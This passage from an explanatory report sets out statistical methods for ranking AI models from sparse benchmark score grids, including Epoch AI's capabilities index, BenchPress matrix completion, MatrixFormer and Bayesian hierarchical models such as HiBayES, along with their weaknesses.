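The first sum covers every observed score. With M systems and B benchmarks, there are M + 2B − 2 values to estimate, excluding the two that the analyst fixes. For the paper's grid, that is 253 values, or about one for every five scores.

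The second part is a regularization term that keeps the ability estimate finite for a system that scores 100% on every benchmark, just as a penalty keeps an unbeaten system's Bradley-Terry rating finite. The penalty is weak, since an ability of 2.65 adds about 0.003 to the loss, as much as missing one score by 5 percentage points. The penalty therefore has little effect on a system with several middling scores, but it can largely determine the position of a system with only very high or very low scores.

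The scale's unit is arbitrary, like its zero point. If we double every slope and halve every ability and difficulty, α(C − D) stays the same, and so do all the predicted scores. Reversing the signs of all the slopes, abilities and difficulties also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it puts the weakest systems at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues fix the zero point and the unit with one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. When they used other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimates changed very little.

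On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year.

### The case for a single scale

A benchmark can separate systems only when their scores are neither very low nor very high. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande. The method links easy benchmarks to hard ones through the systems tested on both, so it can compare systems that are years apart. It needs no new tests or votes, and the fit takes seconds.

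The fit also uses no information about release dates or computing power, so it does not assume that newer systems are more capable. The estimated abilities still rise roughly in a straight line over time, and their order broadly matches what users report.

Ho and colleagues also tested the predictions by dividing the scores into ten parts and predicting each part from a fit to the other nine. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, and the predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Other statistics in the paper imply an error of about 7 points for the scores used in the fit, so the model partly fits noise, as expected with so few scores per estimated value.

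A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% did as well as the S-shaped curve in this test, accounting for 87% of the variation. On the straight line, going from 90% to 95% takes half as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60%, but on the S-shaped curve it takes nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. Because both fit the scores equally well, the order of systems on the scale is better supported than the distances between them.

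### A check against longer tasks

Ho and colleagues compared ability with a measure from outside the grid, the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the systems with known horizons to fit a line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). On the fitted line, the horizon doubles with each additional 0.19 units of ability.

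Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Only 18 of the 38 had enough systems in common with METR's data to compare, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it had only about ten systems, and a high R² is easy to get by chance with so few.

The combined scale's 0.85 is also based on few systems. From the paper's description, the overlap appears to be about 26 systems, which leaves about ten for the test. Newer systems tend to have both higher abilities and longer horizons, so any measure that rises steadily with release date would predict horizons fairly well. The result is good evidence that the scale follows general progress, but weaker evidence that it correctly orders two systems released in the same month.

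### Where one number misses

The residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores, show where a single ability does not fully explain a system's scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini systems beat their predictions and several Claude systems fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that combine text and images.

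These system-by-benchmark interactions could distort the bridge in the four-system example. For instance, a Claude system tested mostly on code would rank too high.

The predictions are better on average for benchmarks with more data, with a mean R² of 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. To see how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues dropped some at random, refitted the scale and repeated this 100 times. The yearly rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the refits. The overall trend is therefore fairly robust, though individual systems can change places without affecting it.

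They also checked whether developers do better on the benchmarks they advertise. They compared two groups of recent benchmarks: nine that at least one of eight large developers had reported, and ten that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, so chance could explain the difference. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect of that size.

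### What the first error bars measured

The error bars on the paper's chart of abilities show how far a system's ability can move from its best estimate before the loss rises by 5%, and they are not confidence intervals. Ho and colleagues calculated the bars for benchmark difficulties the same way.

The length of such a bar reflects how tightly the scores constrain the system's ability. The bar is short if the system has several scores on the steep parts of the curves, because even a small change in its estimated ability makes the predictions worse. If all its scores are near 0% or 100%, the bar is long, because the estimate can change a lot without making the predictions much worse.

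But the 5% threshold isn't based on a probability, so the bars have no stated coverage. If the errors were independent and equally large, a standard 95% interval for this grid would end where the loss had risen by about 0.4%, and bars that end at 5% would be nearly four times as wide. The errors aren't independent, though, because a system that is unusually good at code will beat its prediction on several coding benchmarks at once. We therefore can't work out the bars' coverage from the 5% rule.

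The rule also makes the width of a system's bar depend on unrelated data. If Epoch AI doubled the grid by adding unrelated systems and benchmarks that the model fitted equally well, the total loss would double, and so would the 5% allowance. The original system's bar would become about 1.4 times as wide, with no new evidence about that system.

These details matter near the top of the ranking, where the ten best systems were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four months of progress at the average rate.

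### Hard benchmarks and split benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few systems do well on these, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Suppose two systems, 0.5 units apart in ability, correctly answer 2 and 4 of a benchmark's 200 questions. A curve through those scores puts the benchmark's difficulty 2.8 units above the stronger system. If the weaker system had answered only one question correctly, the difficulty would be 1.4 units above the stronger system. That one answer changes the estimated difficulty by more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet a change of half a percentage point in a predicted score has almost no effect on the loss. The estimate becomes reliable only when stronger systems start to score near the middle of the range.

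The method also gives every score the same direct weight in the loss, regardless of how many questions it covers. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, but a system's MMLU result counts as one score. Splitting MMLU into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight, even though the answers would be the same. The ranking therefore depends partly on how designers divide their questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the answers to individual questions instead, which would solve this problem but exclude the many benchmarks that publish only totals. Analysts can also give more weight to the benchmarks they trust, but they have to justify the weights.

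### The public index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as the group's own independent product. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model. The earlier version used the loss above, then stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150:

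index = 130 + 20 · (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

With the paper's ability estimates of 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5, one original unit is about 24 index points, and o3 scores about 147. A score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, because the zero point is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That claim depends on the S-shaped curve, but a straight line predicted the left-out scores equally well.

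Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 systems, and explains how the group prepares the scores. The group subtracts the effect of guessing, so a score of 40% on questions with four options counts as 20%. It also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. In the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers, 43% of the problems had faults, so a raw score of 57% counts as full marks. If a system has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, the index uses the highest. This is meant to capture the system's best performance, but it favours systems tested in more settings.

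The index keeps the paper's minimum of four benchmarks per system. With only four scores, one unusual result can still change a system's position on the scale considerably.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. To counter this, it uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which also report unfavorable results. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores from developers, and 13 of those date from before 2023, so the problem mainly affects where older systems are placed. The list of benchmarks now also includes METR's time horizons, so agreement between the index and those horizons is no longer an independent check.

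Each index value can be converted back into an expected score on any benchmark, but real systems vary widely around that score. In the data Epoch AI published for an early version of the index, Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in one particular configuration, had index values within 0.02 points, at about 138.6. They scored 40%, 64% and 73% on a mock exam for a mathematics competition. Epoch AI's 90% band around the expected score shows uncertainty about the average for systems at that level, so many individual systems fall outside it.

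For the index values themselves, Epoch AI replaced the 5% rule with the bootstrap, applied to the benchmark scores. Epoch AI gave these values for 1 September 2026, shortly before the change to a Bayesian model:

| System | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
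| GPT-5 | 150 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | none |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |

The top four are within 1.4 points of each other, and each interval is about 6 points wide. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no intervals because the scaling fixes their values in every refit, although Epoch AI doesn't know their abilities exactly. Any uncertainty about those two becomes part of the other systems' intervals. The top systems share much of that uncertainty, since a refit that changes the distance between the two fixed systems before scaling moves all the top systems together. So, as with Arena's ratings, we can't tell from their overlapping intervals whether one leads another.

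### Separate scales for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics and for software engineering. These versions keep every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the systems' abilities, using their scores in that subject alone. A system needs at least two benchmarks in the subject with scores between 5% and 95%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative.

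If a system has 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics scores match those expected of a system with a general index of 160. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude had software values above their general values, and their mathematics values tended to be below them. The gap in mathematics was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These differences make the pattern in the residuals easier to read, but a value can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so a small gap may reflect one unusual test.

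The subject versions can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in general, because each benchmark's slope already depends on how quickly its scores rise relative to the general index. Suppose that scores on a mathematics benchmark rise from 20% to 80% while the general index rises by 13 points. The general fit gives the benchmark a slope of 0.21, and the mathematics version uses that slope to convert the rise back into 13 points. If the general index had risen by 26 points instead, the slope would have been 0.11 and the mathematics version would have shown 26 points. In both cases, mathematics appears to improve at the same rate as everything else. The subject versions can still show a sudden jump by one system, or a change in how one company's systems compare with their rivals.

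## Predicting missing scores with matrix completion

A prediction based on a single ability number can miss a system's actual score by a wide margin, as it did for the three systems that Epoch AI's index placed almost level. Matrix completion gives each system several numbers and uses them to predict the empty cells of the grid. Film services use it to predict how a customer would rate a film from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. In June 2026 Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied it to AI benchmarks with a method called BenchPress.

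### How much benchmarks repeat each other

Missing scores can be predicted because results on different benchmarks are often closely correlated. A system that does well in mathematics competitions usually does well at fixing software, so a developer who has run one test can estimate the other result fairly well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the closest match to each benchmark in their grid. Of the 132 benchmarks that shared at least five systems with another, 127 had a match with a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.85 in size. The median size of the correlation with the closest match was 0.97, where 1 would mean that one score determines the other exactly.

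Some of these matches come from small samples. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, correlate at 0.99, but only five systems have scores on both. With so few systems, two unrelated benchmarks would correlate at 0.97 or more about once in 160 tries, so a search through 100 unrelated candidates would find at least one such match nearly half the time.

A rough prediction can still help someone decide whether to pay for a test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't argue for abolishing the predictable benchmarks, because running one can still reveal where a system fails or whether its training data included the questions.

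### What low rank means

Suppose that each system has one number for its strength and each benchmark has one weight, and that multiplying them gives the system's score, measured from the benchmark's average. If A's strength is 2 and B's is 1, A is twice as far from the average as B on every benchmark. Knowing all of A's scores and one of B's is then enough to fill in the rest of B's row. A grid with this pattern has rank 1. A rank-2 grid adds a second product:

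x_mb = u_m1 · v_b1 + u_m2 · v_b2

Here x_mb is the score of system m on benchmark b. The two u's describe the system, and the two v's describe the benchmark. The second u and the second v might represent a leaning towards coding and away from mathematics.

A rank-r grid of scores for M systems on B benchmarks has r(M + B − r) free parameters. With 84 systems, 133 benchmarks and rank 2, the grid has 11,172 cells but only 430 free parameters, so 2,604 known scores might be enough to fill in the rest.

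The ability scale of Ho and colleagues is closely related to matrix completion. It sets the logit of a score to α(C − D), where C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Subtracting each benchmark's average logit leaves a rank-1 matrix. Adding a second factor allows systems to have different strengths.

### Two ways to fill a grid

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits any grid into rank-1 layers and gives each layer's size, called its singular value. The rank is the number of layers with a size above zero. Searching for the grid with the fewest layers takes too long in practice, so nuclear-norm minimization looks for a small total size instead:

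minimize ½ Σ (z_mb − x_mb)² + λ · (sum of the singular values of Z)

Z is the completed grid, the first sum covers the known cells, and a larger λ gives a simpler grid that fits those cells less closely.

In a two-by-two grid with 1 in three cells and an unknown t in the fourth, the singular values add up to √(t² − 2t + 5) when t is at most 1, and to 1 + t when it is larger. Nuclear-norm minimization picks the t that makes this sum smallest, which is t = 1. The two rows are then identical, so the grid has rank 1. But the method also favours small numbers. If the known cells are 1, 2 and 2, with the 1 diagonally opposite the unknown cell, the rank-1 answer is 4, but the method picks 1.

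Emmanuel Candès and Benjamin Recht proved in 2009 that matrix completion recovers most large low-rank grids exactly if enough cells are known and every cell had the same chance of being known. Benchmark grids don't meet the second condition because their known scores are concentrated in popular systems and benchmarks.

Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) report in *N²-Bench* that methods with guarantees of this kind often do worse when the gaps follow a pattern. The evidence is clearer for a technique that discards small singular values, which did badly on film ratings and on step counts from a health app. Soft-Impute, which shrinks the singular values, roughly matched methods that borrow values from similar rows or columns. In their one task with AI systems, they hid cells at random, so it doesn't test the pattern of gaps found in benchmark grids.

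BenchPress uses alternating least squares, which fixes the rank in advance. It starts with random numbers for the systems, finds the best numbers for the benchmarks, then uses those to improve the systems' numbers, and repeats. Each step is an ordinary regression. At rank 1, a benchmark's number is

v_b = Σ u_m · x_mb / (Σ u_m² + λ)

where the sums cover the systems that took the benchmark. If two systems with u = 1 and u = 2 score 0.5 and 1.1 above average, and λ = 0.1, then v is 2.7/5.1, or 0.53. A third system with u = −1 should score 0.53 below average. The result can depend on the random start, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

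### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 4,493 public scores for 188 systems and 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the grid. They merged near-duplicates, such as one system at several reasoning settings, because otherwise a method could look accurate by copying a score from one version to another. They then kept only systems with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting main grid has 84 systems and 133 benchmarks and is about three times as full. Looser and stricter filters gave similar or slightly better accuracy. The scores still come from different test settings, so BenchPress predicts the score someone would probably publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

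To choose the rank, they hid known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the lowest error with both percentages and logits. They then removed the 17 newest systems from the training data, so that the method couldn't use scores from closely related systems of the same age. Two factors were still best with logits, while one, two and three did about equally well with percentages.

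They also examined blocks of the grid with no gaps:

| Systems | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor | By two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages partly reflect the size of the blocks. After we subtract the averages, a block of six systems can have at most five factors, and a block of four benchmarks can have at most four. The blocks are good evidence for one dominant factor, but the evidence for exactly two comes mainly from the prediction test. That test doesn't show that systems differ in only two ways, because a third factor would add about 210 numbers to estimate, and with so few scores the added noise could outweigh a real pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos expect that a larger grid might reveal a third factor.

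The first factor looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on it, although a suite of safety tests has one of the smallest. The second factor separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on this second factor, so anyone building a single ranking has to decide how much it should count.

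### How BenchPress predicts a score

BenchPress converts percentages to logits and rescales each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then predicts

x̂_mb = average of system m + average of benchmark b − overall average + u_m · v_b

where the last term is the rank-2 correction, and converts the result back to a percentage. The rescaling has already set the benchmark averages and the overall average to zero, so in effect the prediction is the system's own average plus the correction.

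This can go wrong when the systems tested on one benchmark are stronger than those tested on another. In the four-system grid without a bridge, A beat B on Test 1 by as many standard deviations as C beat D on Test 2. BenchPress would therefore predict 70% for A on Test 2, the same as C's score, without warning that the data don't determine whether A or C is better. In effect, the rescaling assumes that the two pairs are equally strong on average, which tends to overrate older systems. In a connected grid, the correction term can remove some of this error.

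When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each system's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points, and adjusting that guess for the system's overall strength gave about 8. Some regression methods were as accurate as BenchPress but left at least 14% of the cells blank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar systems and asked it to make the predictions. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the systems and benchmarks, and 3.5 with them. They suspect that the names helped partly because GPT-5.5 had memorized published results.

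### From predicted scores to rankings

For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of systems with at least one predicted score. BenchPress ordered 83.8% of untied pairs correctly, and 92.1% of those whose true scores differed by at least five points.

The gap between these two figures comes from the close pairs. About 23% of the pairs differed by less than five points, and the published totals imply that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of them correctly, little better than chance. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. Leading systems are often less than five points apart. BenchPress also recovered only 72% of the systems in the true top tenth of a benchmark, even though it kept the known scores on each list.

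We could also average each completed row to get an overall ranking. This would compare every system on the same benchmarks, but it would add no evidence, since the predictions for a system come from its known scores and the patterns in other rows. Treating the predicted cells as real results would make the error bars much too narrow.

Averages can also hide mistakes because errors in different subjects can cancel out, as Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, a study of how to shorten benchmarks. If the predictions are five points too high in coding and five too low in mathematics, the overall average looks perfect.

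### Predicting new systems

A new system has few scores, so a developer might run a handful of benchmarks and predict the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 systems released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each system, they trained BenchPress only on older systems, revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen scores, and predicted the rest. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

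Part of this improvement comes from how they calculated the error, because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. The typical system in this test had 34 known scores, so revealing ten made 29% of its errors zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21, and its median error with ten revealed was 0.5 points. The three systems with the most scores give a better idea of the real accuracy:

| System | Known scores | Error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
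|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

A few scores do help a great deal, but the error with ten is probably nearer to 4 or 5 points than to 2.6.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their best set of five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) predicts a system's public scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The same counting rule makes this set look more accurate than it is. They also chose the set using the same scores on which they measured its error, and they advise repeating the search for any other grid.

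### Which predictions to trust

The error for the hardest system to predict was about 40 times the error for the easiest. Predictions were better for systems that had many known scores, high scores or scores similar to another system's, and for those that reason step by step before answering. Including recent systems in the training data also helped. Benchmarks were easier to predict when they had many known scores, correlated closely with another benchmark and showed little spread between systems. Removing all the other benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference. The method is therefore least reliable for systems with an unusual mix of strengths, whose untested abilities are also the hardest to guess by other means.

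Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate the likely error of each prediction from the factors above and from how much several prediction methods disagree. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median actual error was 1.8 points.

They also turned these risk estimates into conformal intervals, which use past errors to decide how wide a range should be. They divided the error on each hidden score by its estimated risk, and took the value q that 90% of these ratios did not exceed. The interval for a new cell is

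predicted score ± q · estimated risk

If q were 2.5, the range would extend 7.5 points either way for a cell with a risk of 3, and 20 points either way for a cell with a risk of 8.

A standard conformal interval contains the true score at least 90% of the time if the new cell is exchangeable with the cells used to set q, meaning that every ordering of these cells is equally likely. This holds even if the rank-2 model is wrong, although a poor model makes the intervals wider. But the guarantee is an average over cells, so the intervals could contain 95% of the true scores for well-known systems and only 70% for unusual ones. Scores in one grid also share systems and benchmarks, so the guarantee holds only approximately here.

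The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide. A prediction of 60% would typically have a range of about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to separate most neighbouring systems on a leaderboard. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured coverage only for 80% intervals, on 23 benchmarks with many scores, and it was very close to 80%. As they raised the number of known scores on the benchmark from 5 to 20, the median width fell from 32 points to 23.

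### Scores that nobody published

BenchPress's error on scores that nobody has reported is unknown, because these tests hid only published scores. When sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave priority to the value in the release announcement, so developers' choices affect the recorded scores as well as which scores are missing.

As an extreme example, suppose that true scores vary around the best possible prediction with a standard deviation of 7 points, and that developers publish only the scores above that prediction. A method trained on published scores would predict about 5.6 points too high. Its median error would be about 3 points on published scores held out for testing, but about 10 points on unpublished scores. Its conformal intervals would also be too high for the unpublished scores, and too narrow because they would be based on the smaller errors from the published ones.

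Real selection is probably milder, since many cells are empty because a test was expensive or didn't exist when the system came out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried BenchPress on HELM, an academic leaderboard where developers have less control because the organizers run the tests themselves. Its median error was 2.9 points, against 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. So scores on some benchmarks help predict scores on others even when developers don't select the results, although BenchPress improved on guessing the median by less than it did on the main grid.

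The predictions could be tested directly by running a random sample of the empty cells and comparing the results. At $500 per cell, roughly the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's cost, 100 cells would cost $50,000.

### Using the answers as well as the scores

A total score discards most of what a system wrote. Helm and colleagues predict missing scores from stored answers, even when the systems answered different questions. An AI model first converts every question and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The similarity of systems i and j is then

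A_ij = Σ w(q, r) · s(i's answer to q, j's answer to r) / Σ w(q, r)

where the sums run over every pairing of a question q that i answered with a question r that j answered. The weight w is large when the questions are alike, and s measures how alike the answers are. The squared distance between the systems is A_ii + A_jj − 2A_ij. Helm and colleagues use these distances to place the systems on an eight-dimensional map, and predict a missing score from the five nearest systems that took the benchmark.

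They tested this on two complete grids, one with 18 tasks from HELM and one with 16 from Every Eval Ever. They hid cells at random and hid half of the questions in the cells they kept. To make the test harder, they ignored all other systems from the same developer. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Grid | Systems | Cells kept | Low-rank completion | Stored answers | Both combined |
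|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 93 | half | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM | 10 | half | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM | 10 | a fifth | 20.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Every Eval Ever | 45 | half | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | a fifth | 14.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Stored answers helped most when there were few systems or few known cells. With all 93 HELM systems, the combined method beat low-rank completion on only half of the tasks. These errors look much larger than BenchPress's partly because they are averages, which large misses pull up, while BenchPress's figures are medians.

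The answers are even more useful if the system has tried a few of the questions. When the system had answered one question per task in the second grid, the error was 7.0 points, compared with 22.4 when using only the score on that question.

This method needs data that often aren't available, because most public leaderboards publish only totals. Hiding scores at random also doesn't resolve the problem of unpublished scores, because Helm and colleagues acknowledge that real gaps depend on the developer, the release date and how well people expect a system to do.

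### Learning from artificial grids

Another approach is to train a method on gaps that depend on the missing values. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, introduced MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial grids. Some grids had random gaps, and in others a value could affect its own chance of being missing. Without further training, MatrixFormer can take an incomplete grid and estimate the possible values of each empty cell and their probabilities.

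Gaps that depended on the missing values still caused large errors. On 42 small datasets from outside AI, MatrixFormer's error was 0.86 standard deviations with random gaps and 1.95 with value-dependent gaps. Soft-Impute's error rose from 1.01 to 3.37. Part of the increase arises because the errors are measured in standard deviations of the hidden values, and selection tends to make those values more alike. But always guessing the true average of the hidden values would give an error of 1, and both methods did worse than this with value-dependent gaps.

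Saha and colleagues also tested MatrixFormer on benchmark scores, including an earlier BenchPress grid of 83 systems and 49 benchmarks. They held out a tenth of the systems at a time, revealed those systems' scores on up to 15 chosen benchmarks and predicted the rest. They compared MatrixFormer with kernel ridge regression, which uses the correlations between benchmarks, but not with the BenchPress method. With 15 benchmarks revealed, MatrixFormer's error on the BenchPress grid was 0.91 standard deviations, against 1.18 for kernel ridge, which did about as badly as guessing each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer also did better on another sparse grid, but it did the same or slightly worse on two grids with few or no gaps.

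An error of 0.91 standard deviations is much less encouraging than a median error of 4.6 points. Saha and colleagues used the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight, and they included systems that had no score on any of the chosen benchmarks. They have not yet tested whether MatrixFormer's ranges contain the true values as often as they should.

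## Bayesian hierarchical models

Most of the methods described so far look for one best set of ratings, abilities or missing scores, and add error bars afterwards. On a sparse grid, many different sets fit the known scores almost equally well. Bayesian statisticians argue that an analyst should therefore report all of them, each with a probability. To calculate those probabilities, the analyst needs a prior for what seemed plausible before any scores came in. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood of the observed scores:

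P(abilities | scores) ∝ P(scores | abilities) × P(abilities)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left-hand side is called the posterior, which covers every unknown quantity at once, including the benchmark difficulties.

Defenders of this approach point out that the other methods make prior assumptions too. The penalty on squared abilities in Epoch AI's earlier fit has the same effect as a prior centered on zero. BenchPress in effect assumed that two unconnected pairs of systems were equally strong. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn that some ways of calculating benchmark results rest on assumptions that their users don't recognize. A Bayesian analyst has to state the prior assumptions, so readers can see them and object to them.

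### Levels for questions, benchmarks, systems and families

A hierarchical model groups its unknowns into levels and estimates how much they vary within each level. Suppose that system m answers question q of benchmark b. A simple model, in which every slope is 1, is

logit P(correct) = θ_m + g_mb − D_b − h_q

Here θ_m is the system's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The term h_q is how much harder the question is than others on the same benchmark, and g_mb is the system-by-benchmark interaction. The priors are

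h_q ~ Normal(0, s_question)

D_b ~ Normal(average difficulty, s_benchmark)

g_mb ~ Normal(0, s_interaction)

θ_m ~ Normal(F, s_system)

F ~ Normal(0, s_family)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and Normal(a, s) is a bell curve with average a and standard deviation s. F is the average ability of the system's family (the systems from the same developer). The five spreads are also unknown, so the analyst gives them priors too and estimates them from the whole grid. If the public record has only benchmark totals, the analyst can't estimate h_q and instead lets the totals scatter around their expected values.

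The interaction term widens the error bars. In the four-system grid with B as a bridge, C led A by 0.27 with a standard error of 0.44, which reflected only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Suppose each system's strength on a test also varies around its ability with a standard deviation of 0.3. The comparison uses four scores, so this adds 4 × 0.09 to the variance, and the standard error rises to 0.74. The grid has too few scores to show whether 0.3 is right, so that figure has to come from other systems that took several tests, or from the prior.

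### Partial pooling

Suppose that a developer's systems have an average ability of 0.5 with a spread of 0.5, and that a new system's scores point to an ability of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.5. The posterior weights each piece of information by its precision, which is one over its squared standard deviation. Both have a precision of 4, so

estimate = (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.4) / (4 + 4) = 0.95

standard deviation = 1/√(4 + 4) = 0.35

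This is partial pooling, which pulls a noisy estimate towards its group's average. The pull weakens as the system's own data become more precise:

| Standard error of the system's own scores | Weight on those scores | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.22 | 0.22 |

If the estimates of the family's average and spread are right, pooling reduces the typical error for its systems from 0.5 to 0.35. Pooling also reduces the overestimate of the top system in a long list, which is often there partly by luck. Among 50 equally strong systems with standard errors of 0.5, the highest observed ability will on average be about 1.1 above the true one. A hierarchical model that estimates little real variation between the systems will remove most of this error.

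Pooling makes a ranking partly depend on who made each system. A system with the same scores, but from a family that averages 1.5, would get an estimate of 1.45 instead of 0.95. That is sensible for predicting how the two systems will do on untried benchmarks, but it would be a poor basis for awarding a prize. Pooling can also hide that a system is dangerously stronger than others in its family.

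### The probability that one system beats another

Few posteriors have a simple formula, so software takes thousands of random draws from them, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves step by step through the possible values and takes more steps among the more probable ones. Each draw is a complete set of abilities, difficulties and spreads. If system A has a higher ability than system B in 3,640 of 4,000 draws, the estimated probability that A is stronger is 91%. The same draws can give the probability that A's ability is at least 0.2 higher than B's, or that A is the best of all the systems.

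Separate intervals for two systems aren't enough to work out the probability that one is stronger than the other, because they don't show how the errors in the two estimates are correlated. Suppose the ability estimates for systems A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.35, and A's estimate is 0.3 higher. If the errors are independent, the probability that A is stronger is 73%. But the errors may be correlated, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties. With a correlation of 0.8, most of the shared error cancels in the comparison, and the probability rises to 91%.

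As with Arena's ratings, two systems can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. If A's estimate is 0.95 and B's is 0, with the same standard deviations and independent errors, their 95% intervals overlap between 0.26 and 0.69, but the probability that A is stronger is 97%. Some Bayesian methods nevertheless use overlap as their rule. For example, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. With equal, independent errors, that requires a probability of about 99.7% that one system is stronger. This rule may suit someone who particularly wants to avoid false claims, but it is much stricter than a 95% threshold.

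### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has published a software package for hierarchical models of evaluation results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who describe the package in *HiBayES*, argue that conventional tests discard information by averaging results first, and that partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

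The first HiBayES example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates success rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers would give about 78% overall, because most of the questions are about reasoning. HiBayES instead gives an overall figure midway between the two domains' success rates.

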